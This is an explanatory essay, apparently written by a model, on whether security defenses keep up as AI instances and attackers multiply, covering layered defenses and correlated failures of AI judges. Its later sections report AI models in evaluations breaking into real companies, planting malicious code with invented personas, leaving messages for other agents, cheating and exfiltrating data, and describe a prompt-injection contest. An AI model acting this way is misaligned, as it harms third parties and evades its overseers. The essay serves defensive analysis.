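# Do defenses scale with the number of AI instances and attackers?

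## What would it mean for a defense to scale with the number of attempts?

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model as their computers allow. Each running copy is an instance, and thousands can run at once. Most of what instances do is harmless, but a person may use one to write a phishing email or look for a flaw in a bank's software, and a model acting on its own may try something its developer has forbidden. An attempt is one try at a harmful outcome, by a person, a person using AI, or an AI alone. Defenses against attempts include filters on chatbots, monitoring of AI systems as they work, software repair and vaccines.

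The worry is that attempts will multiply as AI instances do, and as more people gain access to them. Each attempt may have only a tiny chance of success, but with enough attempts, at least one is likely to succeed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes several ways the number of attempts could grow in computer security. AI could bring in new attackers by lowering the skill they need. It could also give each attacker more agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and it could help people write software faster, which would leave more software to attack.

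The usual reply is that defenders get AI too. Lohn agrees that reliable agents could raise the number of defenders per target, and that defenders can pool what they learn, whereas an attacker who shares a technique risks warning the victims. The US National Academies, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expect attackers to gain more in the near term, because scouting a target, finding a flaw and deceiving an employee are easier to compress into fewer steps than checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing repairs without breaking anything. Over a longer period, they think the advantage could pass to defenders, who can see into their own systems in a way that outsiders cannot.

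Attackers and defenders both get more of everything, so the reply is true but incomplete. It leaves out how much better a defense has to become when the number of attempts doubles, which we can calculate.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past every defense, and let N be the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

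1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million and a million attempts, the total chance of at least one success is 63%. It is below 100%, even though a million attempts produce one success on average, because some sets of a million attempts have no successes (37%) and others have two or more (26%). The table shows the total chance for the same p at other values of N, and the p that would hold the total chance at 1%.

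| Attempts (N) | Chance of at least one success if p is one in a million | p needed to hold the total chance at about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 1 billion |

When N × p is small, it roughly equals the total chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so if attempts increase tenfold, p must fall to a tenth of its value to keep that chance the same. Lohn likewise argues that when attackers can launch more attacks in the same time, defenders must lower each attack's chance of success just to keep the rate of intrusion the same. A defense therefore scales if it can lower p about as fast as N rises, at a cost the defender can sustain. Holding p at a fixed value above zero is not enough, however small that value is.

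The formula can mislead, mainly because it assumes that attempts are independent. In a companion paper on layered defenses, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Lohn observes that today's worms and botnets repeat one technique, so a target that withstands the first try typically withstands them all. A million identical tries are then closer to one attempt than to a million independent ones. The attacker also doesn't fully control N, because each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice something, trace the attack to its source and shut down the machines behind it.

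### How many successes are tolerable

Holding the total chance at 1% makes sense for some harms and would be absurd for others.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the formula to the extreme case, in which a single success ends civilization. Suppose that E people, groups or states each control some means of ending civilization, and that each has the same probability P of using it in any given year. Each holder's year counts as one attempt, so civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). Machine intelligences count toward E if they have the means, while a working defense lowers E. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With ten thousand holders and P at one in ten million, the risk reaches 1% in roughly ten years. With a million holders, P would have to be one in a billion for the risk to take that long to reach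 1%. Nobody has measured P, and Sotos picked these values to illustrate the model, so the resulting times deserve little weight. But whatever the values, the formula implies that if E grows a hundredfold, P must fall a hundredfold to keep the risk about the same.

Losses from fraud, by contrast, add up, and no single theft is decisive. The important measure is the expected total loss, which is the expected number of successes, N × p, multiplied by the average loss. McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that a sensible business wants some fraud, since checks strict enough to stop all of it would drive away honest customers worth far more. Sellers of games or streaming, whose margins often exceed 90%, can accept a good deal of fraud, while sellers of phones and consoles earn less on each sale and screen more strictly. The tolerable number of successes is therefore above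 zero, and it can grow with honest trade.

Regulators track payment fraud this way. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), fraud in the European Economic Area stayed at around 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024, while the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion in a year. The rate is rounded to a single significant digit, which could hide quite a large change. Since 2020 the law has required strong customer authentication, a second proof of identity, for many payments. The authority credits it with reducing the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but fraudsters have responded by manipulating payers into approving the transfers themselves. The payment system keeps running despite billions in losses. If a million fraud attempts each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, one payment would be stolen on average. In Sotos's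 model, where one success is enough to end civilization, the same numbers leave civilization a 37% chance of survival.

### What the defense costs as attempts multiply

The test also asks whether the defender can keep paying, and that depends on how the bill grows.

A software fix is a fixed-cost defense because the developer has to develop it only once. After users install it, every attempt through that flaw fails, so p for that route is zero and N no longer matters. Lohn notes that a patch or a forced password change in response to one attacker also shuts out any others who had found the same way in. However, a fix stops only attempts through the flaw it addresses, and the next flaw needs another fix.

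Screening is a per-attempt defense. If a company checks each request to its chatbot for signs of misuse, ten times as many requests require ten times as many checks. The company can't know beforehand which requests are attempts, so it must also pay to check the harmless ones, and its costs grow with total traffic rather than with the number of attackers. Where customers pay by use, income grows with traffic too, so the company can afford the screening as long as each check costs little relative to the request.

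For some defenses, the work grows faster than the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and sends each from a different account. A defender could look for the pieces by comparing every request with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n requests. A thousand requests need about half a million comparisons, and a million requests need about 500 billion, so a thousand times the traffic takes about a million times the work. No defender with heavy traffic could do this for long. It would need a method that skips most of the pairs, and that method could miss some of the pieces.

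### Detection and false alarms

All screening misses some real attempts and flags some harmless activity. The detection rate is the share of real attempts that a defense flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags.

If a filter is the only obstacle and every attempt it misses succeeds, p equals the filter's miss rate, so a detection rate of 99% means a p of 1%. Cutting p tenfold requires a detection rate of 99.9%, and cutting it a hundredfold requires 99.99%. These detection rates differ by less than one percentage point, but each step up offsets another tenfold rise in attempts.

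A defender can always catch more attacks by flagging more, but a filter that flags everything is useless. Axelsson (1999) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are usually the main limit on such a system, and explained why with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

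Intrusions are rarer still among the events that a computer network logs. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of them from real intrusions. Even if a detector catches all twenty and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false, and Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped paying attention by that point.

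If attempts rise while harmless activity stays level, a larger share of alarms is genuine, so each one is more worth investigating. Axelsson expected that share to fall, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. With AI, the share could rise or fall, since wider use increases both ordinary requests and attempts. In both cases the number of alarms rises, and people or software must investigate them.

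### Why the historical record does not settle it

The historical record might show whether defenses keep up when technology gets cheaper for attackers and defenders alike. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that technological revolutions have hardly changed the offense-defense balance, which is what an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor consumed a large part of the internet economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though tanks and aircraft replaced swords.

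Tabarrok's explanation, which the essay itself calls underdeveloped, is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers and a hacker needs good security, so a tool that helps attack more than defense, or the reverse, does not clearly favor anyone. A follow-up essay, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds that defenders adjust. Accurate long-range rifles did not bring a wave of presidential assassinations, because the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than its carriers.

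Reported cybercrime losses have risen since 2023, reaching $20.877 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), which cites reports to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The 2025 total was 26% higher than the year before. Losses grew much faster than the economy, which weakens Tabarrok's claim but doesn't refute it, since they are less than a tenth of one percent of US output and reported losses can rise when more victims report them.

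The evidence from war has drawn the fullest published reply, Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024). O'Keefe objects that deaths do not measure the balance, because the theory concerns how easily one state can take territory from another, and a strong defensive advantage can make wars longer and bloodier, as perhaps in the First World War. O'Keefe also argues that a long-run average is little comfort to a society conquered during a temporary offensive advantage, and that an AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, for instance if it made the air unbreathable. O'Keefe's remaining argument was that the worst wars have been getting deadlier, but O'Keefe moved away from it after a commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that the peak death rate had risen in three of the century-to-century comparisons and fallen in two.

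The objection about self-defense seems the most damaging when it comes to the number of attempts. Readers of Tabarrok's essay, including Wei Dai and David Manheim, pointed out that a lone person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to protect. The explanation for past stability therefore fails for the attackers whose numbers AI might increase. Another commenter, gwern, added that the historical record cannot include weapons that no sane government would use, and that fewer than ten states have ever been in a position to consider using nuclear weapons.

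The argument from adjustment is stronger, at least for harms that add up. Banks and navies learn from losses and spend accordingly. But the argument assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that the defender can survive until it is in place. Sotos doubts both assumptions for biotechnology, where a defense may have to be developed, manufactured and distributed before an outbreak takes hold, and where each new agent may require a different defense. In theory, the balance between attack and defense also need not stay constant. In the simple models in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment on both sides favors the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high.

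## How many more attempts can layered defenses absorb?

When attempts increase tenfold, each attempt's chance of success has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected number of successes the same. Few defenses can improve that much by themselves, so defenders stack them. An attacker who wants a company's files may have to log in with a stolen password, get around restricted permissions, and avoid detection by software that looks for odd behavior. Each of these defenses is a layer, and security engineers call the approach defense in depth. If layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two layers that each let through one attempt in ten would together let through one in a hundred.

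In the 2025 paper on layered defenses, which also went to the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn calculated how well this multiplication protects a defender as the number of attempts grows. It has one model for layers that block attackers, another for layers that slow them down, and a third for attackers who learn from their failures.

### Layers that block

In the blocking model, an attempt succeeds only if every layer fails to stop it. Here p stands for the chance that a single layer fails. With n layers, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n, which takes the place of the single p used earlier. The chance L that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then

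L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

When L is small, the formula simplifies to N ≈ L/p^n, where N is the number of attempts a defender can face before the total risk reaches L.

Lohn's starting example has ten layers, five attempts and a tolerated total risk of one in a thousand. Each layer can fail up to 43% of the time, because all ten then fail together only about once in 5,000 attempts. An eleventh layer of the same quality multiplies the tolerable number of attempts by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, and about 16 extra layers multiply it by a million. If each layer fails only 10% of the time, every extra layer multiplies the number by ten, so six extra layers multiply it by a million.

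| Attempts | Layers needed if each fails 10% of the time | If each fails 43% of the time | If each fails 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 14 | 110 |
| 1 million | 8 | 22 | 175 |
| 1 billion | 11 | 30 | 241 |
| 1 trillion | 14 | 39 | 306 |

The table shows how many layers keep the total risk at about 1%. In each column, every thousandfold rise in attempts adds roughly the same number of layers, so the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This is still true in the last column, where attackers beat each layer nine times in ten, but hardly anyone could run 175 separate defenses.

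Defenders can also make their existing layers harder to beat. With ten layers, offsetting a millionfold rise in attempts requires cutting each layer's failure rate from 43% to about 11%. But if better AI models raise the failure rate of eight layers from 10% to 20%, each attempt becomes 2^8, or 256, times as likely to succeed, which is as bad for the defender as a 256-fold increase in attempts. AI may make attempts both more numerous and more skillful, and the increase in skill can do more damage.

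Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate. This is a cautious choice because, for a given average failure rate, equal layers let the most attempts through. For example, two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attempts, while a perfect layer and a useless one have the same 50% average but let none through.

### Layers that delay

In Lohn's delay model, an attacker eventually breaks through every layer, but each layer takes time to break, and defenders are searching for the attacker throughout. The defenses succeed if defenders find the attacker before the last layer is broken.

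Let τ be the time an attacker needs to get through one layer and λ the rate at which defenders discover intruders. The attacker stays hidden through one layer with probability e^(−λτ), and through n layers with probability e^(−λτn). If breaking a layer takes as long as the defenders' average search, λτ equals 1 and the attacker survives each layer undiscovered 37% of the time. The total risk is

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N,

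which is the blocking formula with e^(−λτ) in place of p. The need for layers is logarithmic again. With λτ at 1 and a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, a million attempts call for 21 layers and a trillion call for 35.

If AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, λτ stays the same and so does each attempt's chance of success. Attackers can fit more attempts into a year, but a few more layers make up for that. If only the attackers double their speed, λτ drops to one half. With 21 layers, each attempt then becomes about 36,000 times as likely to succeed, and the defender needs 42 layers to restore the old risk.

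Lohn doubts that the relative speeds are easy to predict. Much of an intrusion is already as fast as it can be, because programs do the scanning, the network limits how fast anyone can copy files out, and attackers have to wait for a person to read a phishing email. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking an account after several failed logins.

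### Attackers who learn

In both models so far, each attempt starts from scratch, whereas real attackers learn from earlier attempts. In Lohn's third model, a layer that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until the defenders catch them. The defenders then repair every layer, and the attacker has to begin again.

Adding layers multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs, but an attacker who can keep their progress after each layer avoids most of that increase. If there are 15 layers and each fails on one try in 20, an attacker who starts from scratch every time needs about 3 × 10^19 tries on average. One who keeps each gain needs about 300, or 20 per layer. Each of those 300 tries still gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker.

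Lohn calculates this chance from the average number of failed tries, which is (1 − p)/p per layer and n(1 − p)/p for the whole stack. If d is the chance that defenders catch the attacker on any one try, the attacker stays hidden throughout with probability (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p). With N_A attackers, the risk of at least one breach is

L = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)]^(N_A).

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each of which takes 20 tries on average to breach, with a 5% chance of detection per failed try. An attacker fails 285 times on average before breaching every layer and has about a one in 2.2 million chance of going undetected throughout, so the chance that at least one attacker succeeds undetected is 4.4%. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to 8.6%, while doubling the number of layers cuts it to about two in 100 million.

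These figures are much too favorable to the defender, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of tries. The attackers who get through are those lucky enough to break each layer in a few tries. When a try has a 5% chance of breaking the layer (p) and about a 5% chance of exposing the attacker (d), the chance that the break comes first is p/(p + d − pd), or 51%. An attacker therefore breaks all 15 layers before being exposed about once in 22,000 campaigns, which is 100 times as often as Lohn's formula implies. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the risk of at least one breach is 99%. If defenders can also catch an attacker on the try that breaks a layer, the risk is still 87%.

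| Layers | Attackers | Detection per try | Risk by Lohn's formula | Risk with lucky attackers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100,000 | 5% | 4.4% | 99% |
| 15 | 200,000 | 5% | 8.6% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| 22 | 100,000 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 4.1% |
| 30 | 100,000 | 5% | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |

The correction changes the numbers a great deal but barely affects the overall pattern. Seven more layers bring the risk back to about 4%. Offsetting a millionfold rise in attackers takes about 21 more layers, rather than the 14 given by Lohn's formula. The correction also reduces the value of better detection. In Lohn's formula, doubling the detection rate helps about as much as doubling the number of layers, but when luck is taken into account, it helps much less than doubling the layers.

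In these models, the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts if the layers fail independently and each attacker has to break them alone. Only measurement can show how often a real layer fails, how often defenders notice an attempt, and whether real layers are independent. There is now some evidence on independence.

### When layers share a flaw

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole stack has one flaw that opens every layer, such as an administrator's account that can switch them all off, and that attackers will find it if it exists. The total risk is then 1% plus 99% of the risk in the blocking model. With a million attempts and layers that each fail 10% of the time, it comes to this:

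| Layers | Risk if layers are independent | Risk with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 64% |
| 8 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 12 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

The first eight layers are worth having. Layers after the tenth add almost nothing, and a defender has to look for the flaw the layers share to get below 1%.

Layers protect less if each attempt has its own small chance of defeating all of them together, for example by deceiving an employee who can override them. The risk per attempt can't fall below that chance however many layers there are, so the total risk rises with the number of attempts, N.

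Nuclear engineers call this common cause failure. In its principles for inspectors, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2014) advises that operators should generally not claim a common cause failure rate better than one in 100,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the equipment has to work. For complex or novel systems, it suggests one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. The draft of a new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, explains that duplicate equipment protects against independent failures, but a design error, a software error or a large fire can disable all the duplicates together. The figure of one in 100,000 is ONR's judgment of what operators can support with data, and it concerns accidents, so it doesn't carry over directly to attacks. If the same rate did apply to each attack attempt, a million attempts would produce ten successes on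 average.

Layers can also share some but not all of their weaknesses. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), an earlier version of this theory, models this with a dependence factor f, which changes p^n to f^(n−1) × p^n. Each layer after the first then fails with probability f × p if all the earlier ones have failed. If p is 10% and f is 5, each added layer stops only half of the attempts that reach it.

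Those numbers are realistic for AI models that check other AI systems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action, with four AI judges, which read the action and give a verdict. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. They did so in 5.2%, which makes f about 4.7. Adding the second judge roughly halved the number of harmful actions that got through, whereas a judge with independent errors would have cut it to about a tenth.

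Adding a third judge helped even less. The first judge alone missed 59 harmful actions, the first two together missed 29, and all three missed 26. The third judge was weaker than the others, missing 17% by itself, but if its misses had been independent of theirs, only about five of the 29 would have remained. Assuming a constant dependence factor therefore overestimates how much each additional judge like these helps, probably because the actions that two judges miss are also harder for the next one to catch.

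The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than either of the first two judges. But the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent layers, using a stricter measure in which passing a case to a human does not count as stopping it. By that measure, any two judges count as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four as 1.65, and the rules plus one judge as 1.9 to 2.1. A defender who already has an AI judge therefore seems likely to gain more from a layer that works differently than from a second judge.

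It also matters whether an improved layer catches harmful actions that the other layers miss. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer by itself missed 20% fewer harmful actions, but the full stack caught no more than before, because three judges together already caught everything the new rules caught. A defender who measured only the rule layer would have recorded a lower p and wrongly expected to withstand more attempts.

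In Yang's tests, the rule layer missed 53% of the cases in one outside set that the rules were not written for. An independent layer that misses half of all attacks only doubles the number of attempts the defenses can tolerate. The tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on the judge, so near-independence on a fixed test set does not guarantee protection against an attack on the whole stack.

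Software has a similar problem, which matters because AI now writes so much of it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program and made many of the same mistakes. They had AI agents write 48 versions and tested them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped. Single versions failed 387 times on average, and groups of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times.

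Layers' failures overlap more when every layer uses the same model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), groups of three or five programs written by language models achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain they would have had if they failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Better models may not solve this, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

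### What each layer costs

Defenders may have to accept trade-offs to get independent layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety techniques and asked which of seven general conditions would defeat each one. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods share at least five of the seven weaknesses, one being that an AI might behave well in training and differently afterwards. Two of the techniques with fewer shared weaknesses would be expensive or produce less capable systems. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that multiplying failure rates is a poor way to estimate the protection from the easiest layers to add, because they may fail together.

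Even with independent layers, a defender has to choose between a few strong ones and many weak ones. In the 2019 paper, Lohn assumed that a layer's price rises in inverse proportion to its failure rate, apart from a minimum failure rate that no amount of money can remove. Suppose that minimum is zero and a layer that fails half the time costs one unit. To hold the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds to 1%, a defender could buy four layers that fail 1% of the time for 200 units, eight that fail 10% of the time for 40, or 19 that fail 37% of the time for about 26. Even weaker layers cost more in total, and the 175 needed if each fails 90% of the time would cost 97 units. The cheapest choice is therefore a fairly large number of mediocre layers, and a thousandfold rise in attempts raises its cost by less than 40%.

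Lohn invented this price curve to illustrate the trade-off, and two problems weaken the case for using many layers. Dependence between layers does more harm as their number grows, and honest users bear a greater burden. Lohn notes that each layer may slow a system down or annoy the people who use it. False alarms also accumulate, because any single layer can raise one. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, four layers stop 4% of them and 19 layers stop 17%, which few businesses could tolerate. AI could investigate alarms before they reach anyone, though that would add a cost for each alarm.

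### Attackers who pool what they learn

The model of learning attackers treats them as strangers. Each has to break every layer personally, since sharing a technique could warn the defenders. That is reasonable for criminals on a forum. It is less so for thousands of copies of one AI model run by a single operator, which could write to a common file that nobody else sees. (Copies may also tend to try the same things, which would help the defender.)

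In the earlier example, 15 layers each take 20 tries to break. If 100,000 copies share every success, and the defenders expel each copy they catch but don't repair broken layers, the copies need only about 300 tries in total to get through all 15. At 5% detection per try, the operator loses about 15 of the 100,000 copies.

The model also leaves out the fact that a repair prompted by one attacker shuts out others too, which helps the defender. If defenders made a complete repair immediately after every catch, the pooling copies would have to break all 15 layers between one catch and the next, and pooling would gain them nothing over working alone. Attackers who did not pool would do worse than in Lohn's model, since another attacker's mistake could wipe out their progress. Attackers' chances therefore depend heavily on how quickly and thoroughly defenders repair what they find.

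Lohn's 2019 paper includes a model of that race. Attackers keep finding and breaking layers, the defenders keep finding and repairing them, and everyone's breaks add up. To have at least one layer standing, the defender needs more layers than

N × (time to find and repair a layer) / (time to find and break one),

where N is the number of attackers. This grows in direct proportion to N, with no logarithm to soften it, and Lohn considers the approach untenable for organizations that face many attackers unless they can repair very fast or slow the attackers greatly. If an attacker takes ten days to break a layer and the defenders take one day to repair it, ten attackers keep one layer down at any time, and 100,000 attackers keep 10,000 down. If the defenders could repair a layer within a minute, the same 100,000 attackers would keep about seven down.

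## Are a million attempts by copies of one model a million separate chances?

The formula for total risk assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model. The copies have the same weights and often receive the same instructions, so their attempts may succeed or fail together.

### How one average can give different totals

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success on every target, 100 attempts on one target succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But the average would also be 1% if the attack always succeeded on one target in a hundred and never on the others. An attacker who picks a target at random and tries it 100 times then has only a 1% chance of success, because all 100 attempts have the same result. The middle column of the table shows a case between these extremes.

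| Attempts on one random target | Every target falls 1% of the time | One target in ten falls 10% of the time, the rest never | One target in a hundred always falls, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

For a given average chance of success per attempt, repeated attempts on one target are most likely to succeed when all targets are equally weak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that success against AI models' safeguards can rise more slowly with repeated attempts than independence predicts, although one model's safeguards failed on every request they tested.

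This helps defenders little if the attacker can switch targets. Someone who makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen targets has a 63% chance of at least one success in all three columns, because each attempt meets a new target. Differences between targets therefore protect most individual targets but not the population as a whole.

The average number of successes is also the same in every column, at one per hundred attempts. In the last column, the successes come all together or not at all. This clustering doesn't change the expected loss from fraud, though the losses come in larger amounts at once. For a harm where even one success is unacceptable, clustering lowers the risk because it makes it less likely that any attempt succeeds.

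The same reasoning applies if the uncertainty is about the model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model will attack whenever it can, and a 99% chance that it never will. Running a million copies leaves the chance of an attack at 1%, but if one happens, all million copies take part. If each copy had a separate 1% chance of attacking, an attack would be practically certain, and about 10,000 copies would take part.

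### How alike copies behave

Real models seem to fall between these two cases. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had to find protected data in a simulated network. They had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organizations online in ten of the runs. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

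| Model | Runs | Runs with action against real targets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8% describes none of these models well. If every run had carried the same chance, nine or more of the ten cases would have come from Mythos 5 in about one in 3,000 such tests. Zero cases in 44 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Copies of Mythos 5 shared a tendency to cross the line, but nearly four in five of them didn't. Models choose their words partly at random, so runs that start from the same point can diverge.

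Even the nine runs are not independent evidence. AISI traced most of the 19 actions it catalogued to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Several runs also had a possible common cause, a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

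Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a clearer case of copies repeating each other. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. In four runs, the model got stuck on the fictional target, found the real company and broke into that instead. It eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real in all four runs, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

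The copies in those four intrusions all attacked the same wrong target, a real company, much as separate researchers often report the same software bug. If that company had been secure, all four might well have failed. We can't estimate from these four cases how often a run makes this mistake, because that also depends on how many runs avoided it.

Anthropic later restarted Opus 4.7 from points in one of these runs. It acted against the real company in about 69% of the replays, and its reasoning questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5%. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system saying access was not permitted, the rate of acting against the company fell to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator brought it to zero. So the copies shared both the original mistake and a response to the warning.

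Other models can respond quite differently to the same situation. In October 2026 Anthropic replayed AISI's most serious run from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Replays probably exaggerate how alike copies are, because they all begin with the same history, including anything the first copy had already decided to do. But the gap between models is hard to explain by chance. It also fits the results in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, where every model sometimes tried to cheat and cheating showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model substantially affects this behavior. If so, running more copies mostly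 repeats the tendency that training produced.

Decisions within a single run may also depend on each other. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into a real company's system, recognized that it was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition for up to ten further actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the run, the model would stop within 500 actions 94% of the time. If every stretch in a run had the same outcome, the chance would stay at 5.5% however long the model ran. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

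Another of its experiments suggests that a model's successive decisions are not fully separate chances to stop. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns in between. The model's recent activity seems to make it more likely to continue.

### Attempts that learn

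Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Lohn's learning attackers kept every layer they had broken, and an attacker can also learn from failures. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at one in 10,000 and doubles after every ten failures. The attacker then has a 65% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 1% without learning.

A public contest gives some idea of how many tries people need when they can adjust as they go. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to write emails that would make an AI email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for (*LLMail-Inject*). The 839 participants knew broadly which defenses they faced. Some faced a text classifier trained to recognize such emails, and others faced a language model that judged each email. Teams that beat the classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success,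 and teams that beat the language model made an average of 506.

Attackers therefore needed almost six times as many tries per success against the judge as against the classifier. That is useful, but a defender who switched to the judge would lose the benefit once attackers could make six times as many attempts. A program that writes and tests its own emails can get through five hundred with far less work than a person.

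The counts don't show how much the teams gained from learning. An attacker who learned nothing and had a fixed one-in-90 chance on each try would also fail 89 times on average before succeeding. A fixed chance would produce a spread about as large as the average, but the reported spread for the classifier was 426, nearly five times the average, which suggests the chance was not fixed. However, the spread could also be wider because teams differed in skill, some levels were harder than others, or teams reused on one level what had worked on another. Measuring the value of guided search would require comparing attackers who get feedback with similar attackers who don't.

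The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the defenses were to beat. In one of the harder settings, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the classifier and 32% beat the judge. But the organizers told teams which steps of each submission had worked and did not penalize failures. An attacker on a real service would usually learn less from each attempt and might lose the account long before making 500 attempts.

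### What repetition gives the defender

If copies behave alike, a defender who catches one learns something about all of them. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run and cut off internal access to the most capable models. That one alert then led AISI to search all 122 runs, and it found misbehavior in ten of them.

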